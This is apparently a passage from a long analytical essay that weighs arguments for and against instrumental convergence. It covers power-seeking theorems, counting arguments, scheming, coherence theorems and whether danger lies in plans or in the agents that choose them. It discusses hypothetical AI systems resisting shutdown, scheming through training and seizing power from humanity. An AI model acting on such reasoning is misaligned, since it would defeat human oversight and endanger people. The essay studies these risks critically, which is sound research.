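With three options, the guaranteed minimum is 25%. If one of the three would destroy humanity, the danger would be enormous even though instrumental rationality didn't favour that option. With ten options, the minimum is only about 0.2%, so the figure depends heavily on how we divide up what Sia could do. Gallow argues that instrumental rationality adds little reason to expect the catastrophic option in particular.

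### Three grades of convergence and four kinds of power

Tarsney starts from a definition of power instead of Bostrom's list. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which its choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent has a set of available strategies, each of which produces a lottery over these outcomes.

Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options. Its utilities come from a distribution that meets his three conditions for ignorance about goals: it is symmetric (it treats all outcomes alike), regular (it rules out no region of utility functions) and almost surely non-uniform (the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes). Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

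Suppose the agent has two options, and a definition of power ranks one above the other. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

- **Weak:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other one.
- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the more powerful option.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the more powerful option with a probability of 1.

The relevant condition has to hold for every distribution that meets his requirements. He then proves which grade each of four definitions of power reaches:

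| Kind of power | What the more powerful option offers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other option offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other option offers, with room to adjust each of them in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

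Inclusion is not absolutely convergent because the agent's favourite lottery may be available under both options, leaving the agent indifferent between them. Interiority rules this out. Suppose one option gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, and the other lets the agent start from those chances and shift one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers one outcome to another can do better with the second option, and so chooses it.

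An agent will also take some risk to gain power of this kind. For example, if the less powerful option is worth 0.50 to the agent, the more powerful option is worth 0.52, and a failed attempt is worth 0, it will try for the more powerful option as long as the probability of failure is below 1 − 0.50/0.52, or about 3.8%.

Relabelling allows comparisons between options that lead to different outcomes, but the results are weaker. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, X, Y and Z. The first option is a lottery that gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels X and Y turns the first option's lottery into one of these two, so the second option has more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers X to Y takes the first option, and an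 agent that prefers Y to X takes the second. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have taken the second option anyway, so the two options are still equally likely to be chosen.

Permuted interiority supports a stronger conclusion, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the first option gives X a probability of 60% and Y and Z 20% each. The second gives Y 60% and the others 20% each, and lets the agent move one percentage point of probability between any two outcomes. An agent that cares only about X still takes the first. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a random agent takes the second with a probability of about 50.8%. This meets the definition of strict convergence, but it would be nearly useless for predicting what a particular agent will do.

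### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

All four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that any definition must do this to be a convergent goal under his conditions. His proof holds for three or more outcomes.

The agent chooses between two abilities. "Exclude" lets it rule out any one of the three outcomes, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. "Boost" lets it give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

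First suppose the utilities are 0, 1 and 1. Exclude rules out the bad outcome and guarantees a utility of 1. Boost makes one of the good outcomes more likely but leaves the bad one with a probability of 1/5, so its expected utility is 4/5 and Exclude is better.

If the utilities are 1, 0 and 0, Boost is better, because with Boost the agent can raise the probability of the good outcome to 3/5, but with Exclude only to 1/2.

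Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals could use a distribution that puts nearly all the probability close to the first pattern, with each of the three outcomes equally likely to be the bad one, and spreads the rest over everything else to make the distribution regular. A random agent would then almost certainly choose Exclude. Under another distribution, concentrated near the second pattern, it would almost certainly choose Boost. Both distributions meet Tarsney's conditions. If a definition ranks Exclude at least as high as Boost, the second distribution refutes the claim that what it defines is a convergent goal. If it ranks Boost at least as high as Exclude, the first distribution refutes that claim.

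Tarsney considers one natural way to measure power with a single number, which is to average the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes. The average is about 0.69 for Exclude and 0.65 for Boost, so Exclude gives more power by this measure. But an agent satisfied by only one outcome will still choose Boost.

Agents that are easy to please most want protection from a few bad outcomes, while agents that are hard to please most want a better chance at a few good ones. Neither ability is more powerful for every purpose, so predicting which one agents will choose requires information about their goals. If we rescale each agent's utilities so that the worst is 0, the best is 1 and the middle one is m, Exclude is worth (1 + m)/2 and Boost is worth (3 + m)/5. Exclude is therefore better whenever m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniform before rescaling,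 m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and 2/3 of agents choose Exclude. We can make this prediction only because we have chosen a particular distribution, and ignorance alone doesn't justify choosing it over the alternatives.

### When near-absolute power is attainable

Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than absolute power, whether it is easy or hard to please. Real agents will probably never have such power, but because expected utility changes smoothly with probability, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as attractive.

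Tarsney mentions two reasons an agent might still not seek power: its prospects may already be very good, or the downsides of seeking power may be too great. He says the most interesting calculation would be how often a random agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off, but he leaves this to future work.

A simple case shows how such a calculation might go. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing. If it tries for absolute power, it succeeds with probability q and gets its favourite outcome, and otherwise it gets its least favourite. With utilities of 0, m and 1, trying is worth q and doing nothing is worth (1 + m)/3. The agent therefore tries if

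q > (1 + m) / 3

If the utilities are again independent and uniform, no agent tries when q is below 33%, half try at 50%, 80% try at 60%, and every agent tries above 67%. The prediction changes from "never" to "always" over a fairly narrow range of q, even though the goals are drawn the same way throughout.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power. Seeking power is usually risky in such a world and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet and private life. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what artificial agents will do there.

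In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that adding assumptions about an agent's environment can strengthen the case for convergence. They note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI system's goals, and they regard the question of convergence as still open. Their example is an environment in which people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take what the systems produce and frustrate most of the systems' goals. Suppose that doing nothing gives the agent in the previous example an 80% chance of its worst outcome and a 10% chance of each of the others. Doing nothing is then worth at most 0.2, so every agent would try for absolute power if its chance of success were above 20%. But the added premise is partly about goals, because these conditions must be bad by the agent's own standards.

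### Why the two verdicts differ

Gallow thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false but finds "grains of truth" in it, while Tarsney defends what he calls its "non-trivial grain of truth". Their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Gallow denies that random desires generally favour acquiring resources, while Tarsney proves that random utilities favour power in senses that he defines. Both can be right if acquiring resources often fails to give an agent more power in Tarsney's senses, because it has drawbacks or closes off other possibilities.

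Tarsney and Gallow also make different assumptions about whether an agent cares how it reaches an outcome. In Tarsney's trees, an outcome has the same utility whichever path leads to it. In Gallow's grand worlds, "outcome X after gathering resources" and "outcome X without gathering them" are different worlds, and their values are independent.

In the earlier example, an agent could move one percentage point of probability between three equally likely outcomes. If an agent can get this ability by gathering some resource, every random agent gathers it on Tarsney's assumptions, but only about 51% do on Gallow's, with values drawn from a normal distribution. Their random preferences between the paths with and without the resource nearly always outweigh such a small gain.

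Tarsney recognises that an agent might have preferences about its own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. If so, he thinks, no goal can be absolutely convergent. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so weak and strict convergence might still hold. The 51% figure is consistent with this.

Neither assumption fits every agent. A person who has promised not to do something may care a great deal about how an outcome is reached. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't care how it gets them, so it is a mistake to draw separate values for the two paths to the same outcome.

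The choice between these assumptions matters less the more power an agent can gain. Suppose that gathering the resource lets the agent pick any of the three outcomes with certainty, at no risk. Even on Gallow's assumptions, about 81% of agents would then gather it, and with ten equally likely outcomes instead of three, more than 99% would. The bias towards keeping choices that Gallow describes therefore supports Tarsney's view that convergence predicts most when the power is near-absolute. This doesn't settle whether an agent would have to disempower people to get such power, or what it would risk by trying.

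## How the count of goals and designs changes the answer

Pac-Man survives under four of the six variants of his goal because the example lists one way to die and two ways to live. Suppose we also record which of eight compass directions he is facing when the ghost catches him. The game is unchanged, but our description of it now has eight death outcomes and two survival outcomes. If all ten have different utilities, dying is best in 80% of the variants.

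Tarsney's conditions don't prevent this, because they require us to treat every outcome on the list alike but don't specify which outcomes belong on it.

### The principle of indifference

When we infer that something is probably true of an agent because it is true of most possible agents, we rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get equal probability unless we have a reason to favour some. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates a well-known problem with this principle using a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox.

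Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle. The puzzle asks for the probability that this chord is longer than the triangle's sides.

- If we pick the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
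- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord, it is 1/4.

Each method of drawing the chord spreads probability evenly over something different, so the question has no answer until we know which method will be used. Knowing that resolves the paradox. The post argues that "what goals will a superintelligent machine have?" is the same kind of question, and that people who answer it by counting have chosen a method without noticing. It still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems.

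### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same weakness to pose a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state in their small world with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for "most" reward functions. With 98 states in Dreamland and two in the right-hand room, the highest of the 100 rewards is in Dreamland in 98% of the variants.

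Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. Thorstad replies that designers could then easily remove the danger by teaching their machines about Dreamland. This might be harder in practice. A real machine that counts sheep would be useless to its builders, and it would still run on hardware that somebody could unplug. If it valued counting sheep, it would therefore have the usual reasons to protect that hardware.

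Alternatively, they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and would value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but he thinks that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If an agent can care no more about a huge network of states than about a single state, we can't conclude much from the model representing shutdown as a single state.

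The best reply is that some descriptions of outcomes are better than others. Few goals that anyone would give a machine depend on which way Pac-Man's body is facing. We could list two outcomes separately only if the goals we are counting tend to value them differently. By that standard, all the ways of being switched off are nearly one outcome, while staying on can lead to paperclips, diamonds or proofs, which different goals value very differently. Staying on would again lead to more outcomes than being switched off, because of what goals are about rather than how many states a diagram includes.

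This reply has a cost, because the theorem counts permutations, and permutations ignore similarity. Take a goal that gives 10 to the cherry, 5 to the apple and 0 to each of the eight deaths. It has 90 variants, and only two of them treat all the deaths alike. Anyone who wants to discount the other 88 needs a different measure, and has to defend it. Suppose that a share c of goals ignore the compass direction, and that the rest value all ten outcomes independently. The share of goals for which death is best is then

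c/3 + 0.8 × (1 − c)

If 90% of goals ignore the direction, death is best for 38% of all goals. If fewer than about 64% ignore it, death is best for most goals. So the defence of the original count depends on a factual claim about which goals are relevant.

### Four ways to weigh goals

| Measure | Reason for using it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all outcomes on a list alike | We know nothing about what the agent wants | Depends on the list |
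| Give more weight to goals with shorter programs | Simple goals may be easier to specify or to learn | Probably favours convergence, but depends on the programming language |
| Treat all histories of the universe alike | It excludes no goal | Convergence on resources may vanish |
| Weight goals by how often training produces them | It describes the machines that people build | Unknown |

To weight goals by program length, we could toss a coin for each bit of the program that computes the utility function. A particular program of n bits then has a probability of 2^−n, so a 100-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a 110-bit one. Arbital's procedure gives equal weight to every program that passes its filters, but this can also give far more weight to simple goals, because many long programs compute the same thing. In 1,000 bits, a goal that needs 100 bits can be written in 2^900 ways if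 the remaining 900 bits have no effect, while a goal that needs 500 bits can be written in only 2^500 ways.

Simple goals tend to value similar outcomes similarly, and they often rank more of something as better. Under these conditions, building an engine was best for every goal in the number-line example. Turner thinks power-seeking goals might have most of the weight under a measure weighted toward simple goals.

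Weighting goals by program length still requires choosing a programming language. If it takes 50 bits to translate programs from one language into another, switching languages could change a goal's weight by a factor of up to 2^50, or about 10^15. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter offers odds of 999,999 to 1 that an agent whose goal was drawn at random, weighted by program length, would not devote itself to making anime catgirls. The post's author broadly agrees but suspects that no encoding of goals is privileged, which would leave the exact odds undefined.

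Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested that most utility functions might not produce convergence at all. Turner shares this intuition for utility functions drawn uniformly over histories, which are complete records of everything that happens. Suppose an agent has ten turns, and on each it can either gather resources or wait. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories, 512 begin with gathering. If every history has an independent value, gathering first is best for 50% of goals, however much the resources would let the agent do. Most goals may still favor survival. If one first move destroys the agent and leaves only one possible history, while the other leaves 512, avoiding destruction is best for 512 out of 513 goals.

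This measure has the advantage of excluding no goals, but nearly all the goals it includes are arbitrary tables of numbers. Even the ten-turn example needs 1,024 separate values. For the real universe, nobody could write the table down or plan with it, so these goals would fail Arbital's test of tractability. The measure also makes maximising utility trivial, because whatever an agent does, even if it tosses a coin at every turn, it maximises the function that gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to all others. Turner's own theorems avoid this by attaching rewards to states and adding them up over time, which he acknowledges is a strong restriction.

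Only the fourth measure describes the machines a forecast is about. Training a neural network does involve a random draw, because developers usually start from random settings of its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. But nobody can calculate which goals training will produce. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* considers every possible setting of an enormous network's weights and expects that only a vanishingly small fraction of those that produce a superintelligence produce a friendly one. The author considers this a more reasonable place to start, but points out that, likewise, hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces such animals with legs all the time.

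### Values an agent could not easily have had

Thorstad (2024) also questions whether permuted variants of an agent's goal are relevant to the agent. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent maximises expected reward given its own uncertainty about rewards. Thorstad argues that this uncertainty already includes any relevant variants, so the agent has no reason to consider the others.

He thinks it more natural to read the theorem as a claim about luck. If an agent accepts shutdown although most variants of its values would favour resisting, slightly different training might have given it values that favour resisting. If so, developers who train many such agents should expect many of them to resist.

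Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who mildly enjoys robbery and is appalled by helping. Some people may have had such values, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have been one of them. If he could also blackmail or murder her, and valued the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500, three quarters of the ways to assign those values would rank a crime highest, but the extra options would do little to make him more likely to commit one.

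This is a good objection to treating permutations as near misses, but how reassuring it is depends on what we know about the agent's upbringing. We have watched many people grow up, so we know that few come to value robbery for its own sake. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could reach that conclusion and still not be motivated by it. The objection shows that we can't infer from the count what training will produce, but it leaves open whether the result will be better than the count suggests.

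### Counting arguments and neural networks

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) make a similar complaint with evidence from machine learning. They criticize an argument about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. As Carlsmith sets it out, the argument is that a scheming model could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. The argument's first premise, that pretending is a good strategy for a wide range of goals, is a convergence claim.

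Belrose and Pope construct an argument of the same form for the false conclusion that we should expect training to produce networks that merely memorise their training examples, a failure called overfitting. A network that has learned these examples must behave in a fairly specific way to get new ones right, but it can get them wrong in almost any way, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all the training examples right is

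19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The share of these functions that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and their weights were usually close to those of the good networks.

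Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility. Dice land on each face a sixth of the time only because manufacturers design them to. If we applied the principle to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect it to balance on its corners. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less to scheming emerging spontaneously.

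The most important reply is that they counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argues that simple functions correspond to more networks, because a simple specification leaves more of the network free to vary. If a program has 1,000 bits, and memorising the examples takes 600 of them while the rule for addition takes 100, then 2^400 programs memorise the examples and 2^900 add. This count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, so the failure of the first count doesn't show that all counting arguments fail.

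A critic in the discussion asked why counting matters if simplicity determines the answer. We can infer that your lottery ticket will lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. But if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost all other possible guesses are wrong. Hubinger's correction doesn't establish that schemers are simpler. Carlsmith considers discussions of simplicity in this context "often problematically vague", and notes that Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down.

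The same critic cites an experiment in which a program learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level, where the coin always was, instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, although an astronomical number of strange goals would still have fitted the training. Another commenter replied that programs like this are far too simple to scheme, and that a machine that understood its situation and had a completely different goal would also collect the coin during training, wherever it was, so moving the coin would not expose it. If that is right, evidence from simple networks can't settle the question about advanced ones in either direction.

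Carlsmith has also defended a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to become a schemer give us reason to worry unless we know something about training that counts against it. He gives the example of a man who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it is reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese one. Learning that he once chose golf over the city's many cinemas shouldn't change our minds much. This seems right, but it makes the count a starting point that even modest evidence about training could outweigh. Belrose defends the words "no evidence" in the title as a fair description of a negligible amount of evidence.

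One could defend the count by restricting the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply it only to whatever explains the other variables. If a machine had a separate "goal slot" that controlled everything it did, we could assign equal probability to each goal the slot could hold. Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because keeping abilities that would serve every possible goal is inefficient. On their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and a "goal" is our summary of them. Someone who doubts this view can still reject the count, since Belrose describes this part of the essay as a fallback for readers who accept some form of indifference.

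All of this concerns which goals training will produce. Belrose and Pope's addition example has no bearing on the separate question of what share of goals would favour gathering resources.

### From goals to designs

*Against Instrumental Convergence*, another forum post, argues that even if most goals favour gathering resources, most designs might not, because many designs may have no goal in the relevant sense. It grants that most utility maximisers would show convergent behaviour but claims that most possible minds are not utility maximisers. In its example, a random search for a program that can run a paperclip factory would probably find one that runs it just well enough to pass the test. When that program had nothing better to do, it might shut down, sit in an empty loop or write fan fiction.

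A commenter objected that claims about a "random program" are largely meaningless without a distribution, since any such claim is true under some distribution. The author suggested weighting all programs by length, discarding those that fail a simple test and drawing from the rest. But the author concedes that simple utility maximisers might be the smallest minds that pass, in which case this weighting would favour them. The difficulty of the test also matters, because a program that sorts pictures of cats has little use for planning, while one that runs a business against competitors may need a great deal of it.

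Other commenters replied that convergence doesn't require a utility function. They suggested it may be enough for a program to imagine possible futures and work backwards from the ones it prefers, since it could then notice that power would let it reach more of those futures. The author's counterexample is a chess program that plans how to win but considers only chess moves, so it would never try to acquire more computers or drug its opponent. The ability to plan is therefore not sufficient either, unless the plans cover the wider world.

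When asked how many programs make explicit predictions to reach their goals, the author answered that "it could be 1% and it could be 99%". The earlier calculation assumed that 10% of designs optimise for a goal, so convergence covered 9% of all designs. With this author's range, convergence could cover anywhere from 0.9% to 89% of all designs.

### Whether capable agents must maximise utility

The usual reason for expecting capable designs to be utility maximisers is the coherence argument. Omohundro's driver going round in circles is an early example of it. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) states the argument in two premises. The first is that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect that the agent cares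 about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.

Thornley argues that no theorem proves the first premise. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't cover dominated strategies. Other theorems do, but they either concern only the agent's beliefs or assume some of the axioms. To connect the axioms with losses, people use money-pump arguments, in which a trader leads the agent through exchanges that leave it worse off. These arguments depend on further assumptions that could be false.

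Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they might still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser, because a utility function gives each option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

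A trader might try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which they don't consider worse. They then swap the album for the egg alone, which they don't consider worse than the album, and end up a dollar poorer. But they could have refused one of the swaps without acting against their preferences. Thornley proposes a policy under which an agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the person keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

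Critics have called the title misleading because, on a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result that links avoiding self-defeat with some kind of consistency. That may be a fair point about the theorems, but the argument about AI depends on expected utility maximisation in particular. A 2025 paper by the philosopher Adam Bales also examines the link between avoiding exploitation and expected utility theory, and Thorstad cites it to support his doubt about whether artificial agents optimise for goals.

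Incomplete preferences would weaken convergence without necessarily removing it. In the earlier choice between settling for outcome C and gathering to choose between A and B, 67% of goals favoured gathering. Suppose that 30% of agents instead have a preferential gap between C and each of the other two. Their preferences allow either choice, so anywhere from 47% to 77% of all agents could gather, depending on what those 30% choose.

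A successful coherence argument would also leave open what the utility function is about. Rohin Shah denies that coherence entails goal-directed behaviour, while Katja Grace holds that it creates a force towards such behaviour, in essays listed on AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page. A perfectly coherent agent could have a utility function over whole histories, and in the ten-turn example only half of such agents would begin by gathering resources.

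## Whether the danger lies in plans or in the agents that choose them

If the danger lay in the plans themselves, doubts about which goals machines will have, or whether they will have any, would matter less. Zack Davis, who writes about AI alignment, has said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger made this claim in more detail in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

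### A random plan for a hard task

Bensinger uses "plan" for any sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a state that is hard enough to reach, and he counts thoughts and text as actions. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that can be written in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain as software). He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

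In the MIRI essay, Bensinger allows that some plans that succeed at such a hard task are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, success usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Third, people are both a resource and a threat, since our bodies and food are made of useful matter and we could build a rival machine. Yudkowsky has similarly said that if building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, this is a fact about reality and not about paperclip maximisers.

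If Bensinger is right, building a machine that only recommends plans may not help much. In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he explains that a lethal plan written by a machine is just as deadly if people carry it out as if the machine does, though people tend to picture a dangerous program as a lion, which is harmless in a cage. Another commenter replied that scientists normally review their plans, and that the builders of the first atomic bomb checked that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Reviewers can only reject dangers they recognise, and they may recognise few in a plan that is beyond their understanding. Still, any review changes which plans people carry out, and Bensinger's random draw doesn't include one.

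### Most plans and most goals

Turner replied to Davis and Bensinger in January 2026. He pointed out that they were not discussing instrumental convergence, although they used the name. In instrumental convergence, "most" refers to goals. Bensinger holds the task fixed, and his "most" refers to the plans that would accomplish it. Turner calls this second claim "success-conditioned convergence". If each plan has a weight, the claim is that the following share is close to 1:

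(weight of plans that succeed and are dangerous) / (weight of all plans that succeed)

The claim that most successful plans are dangerous and the claim that an agent will choose a dangerous plan can each be true without the other. Suppose that 1,000 plans of equal weight would accomplish a task, that 990 of them are dangerous, and that the ten safe ones require the least effort. Then 99% of successful plans are dangerous, but any agent that wants to succeed with the least effort will choose a safe one. If the ten plans that require the least effort are instead the only dangerous ones, 99% of successful plans are safe, but the same agent will choose a dangerous one.

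Nobody has calculated what share of successful plans for whole-brain emulation would be dangerous, and a commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that it is high. Gathering resources may make a plan more likely to succeed, but it can also make the plan longer, and the random draw favours short plans. Suppose that a modest plan takes 1,000 bits to write and succeeds 9% of the time, while a plan to take over the world takes 1,020 bits and succeeds 90% of the time. Learning that the plan succeeded favours the takeover by a factor of 10. But if each extra bit halves a plan's weight, the 20 extra bits count against it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The modest plan is still about 100,000 times as likely. The takeover could make up the difference if it had over 100,000 times as many working variants. This would have to be shown, but it is possible, because a plan that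 overpowers every obstacle may still work when its details change.

Another commenter agreed that a random short plan would probably be catastrophic, but thought this was because it would be something like "run this strange program on your computers and do what it tells you". The commenter called the argument mostly circular and doubted that we can learn much about AI in practice from such plans. Bensinger answered that building a dangerous AI is just an extra step in how the plan destroys the world. This answers the charge of circularity. But if most short plans work this way, they are dangerous because of what the AI they create would choose to do, so the claim about plans would depend on a claim about agents.

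### The plan-choosing function

Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, habits and search methods. He claims that nobody can predict danger from advanced AI without assuming something about its psychology, but he doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe.

He imagines himself in a hallway with a room full of apples at one end and a room full of bananas at the other. Each room has a one-way door, and he has only a few minutes. Reality determines that he can't eat both fruits, whatever he wants and however he thinks, but the layout of the building doesn't determine which room he will enter.

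To predict that, we need a plan-choosing function f, which takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. Turner argues that people who locate the danger in the task itself are tacitly assuming a particular f. If S(p) is the probability that plan p succeeds, it is

f_success = the plan with the highest S(p)

An agent could instead use f_safe, which returns the plan with the highest S(p) among the safe plans only. Turner assumes for the sake of argument that this agent can tell correctly which plans are safe. Its chance of success is then lower by an amount called the alignment tax:

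tax = (highest S(p) among all plans) − (highest S(p) among safe plans)

The size of the tax is a fact about the world. Whether an agent pays it depends on f.

The tax is at its maximum when no safe plan could succeed. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, and he accepts that the danger there is in the task. He doesn't think Bensinger or Davis regard useful technology this way. Even in the torture example, f affects what happens, because an agent restricted to safe plans would leave the task undone.

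When the tax is zero, some safe plan works as well as any dangerous one, and Turner attributes any remaining danger purely to psychology. But the number of dangerous plans can still matter. An agent that cares only about success is indifferent between plans that are equally likely to succeed. If 1,000 plans tie for the best chance of success and 990 of them are dangerous, an agent that picks among them at random will pick a dangerous one 99% of the time.

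In between, an agent has to trade safety against success. Suppose that the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, so the tax is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the agent subtracts a penalty d from the score of any dangerous plan. It chooses the safe plan if

0.7 > 0.9 − d, or d > 0.2

An agent with no penalty chooses the dangerous plan. An agent with a penalty of 0.3 accepts this tax but wouldn't accept a tax of 40 points. Forecasting what an agent will do therefore requires estimating both the tax and the penalty.

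Thorstad makes a similar point about the penalty when he asks how badly misaligned a machine would have to be to disempower humanity. It might assign far too little disvalue to human disempowerment, making d too small, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable gain outweighs even a large penalty, which he calls "rapid swamping". He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, whether it would consider doing this. It refused, and said that its aim would be to end suffering and save lives. The example illustrates that a lethal plan can exist, and even be the fastest, without a system choosing it, though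 a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable machine would do.

Turner finally applies this to Bensinger's random draw. The draw is itself a way of choosing a plan, since it picks plans at random, with more weight on short ones, until one succeeds. A machine with an aversion to lying would choose differently, as would one that hated people. The share of successful plans that are dangerous therefore predicts what a machine will do only if the machine chooses roughly as the draw does. Turner adds that instrumental convergence also needs psychological assumptions, since his own theorems apply only to retargetable decision procedures.

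He does not rule out a weaker conjecture, that optimising a system hard for success may by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. This conjecture preserves much of Bensinger's worry, but as a claim about what optimisation does to AI systems.

### The gas and the door

The best reply to Turner came from a commenter on his post, who agreed that an AI's design matters in principle but argued that counting could still explain what happens in practice. The commenter imagined two equal containers of gas with an open sliding door between them. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles have that many on the left. A device could in principle track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them pass only from right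 to left, but the explanation is still a good one when an ordinary person closes the door.

The explanation works because, with many particles, nearly even arrangements far outnumber uneven ones. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% on the left is about 14% with 100 particles, but only about 1 in 10^23 with 10,000. A real container holds vastly more particles than that.

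Similarly, if most programs that would lead to whole-brain emulation would also kill everyone, that fact might be a good first explanation of why a particular attempt ended badly. The commenter had no firm opinion on whether it would be a good explanation, but thought Turner needed a better argument than the mere possibility of a machine that favours safe plans. Turner answered that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs instead of the way we pick from it. The commenter thought blaming the space could be fair as shorthand, as it is with the gas.

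Counting works for the gas because closing a door does almost nothing to favour one arrangement of particles over another. To see how much favouritism a count can withstand, let K be the largest factor by which a process multiplies the weight of any option. Then

chance of a safe plan ≤ K × (share of successful plans that are safe)

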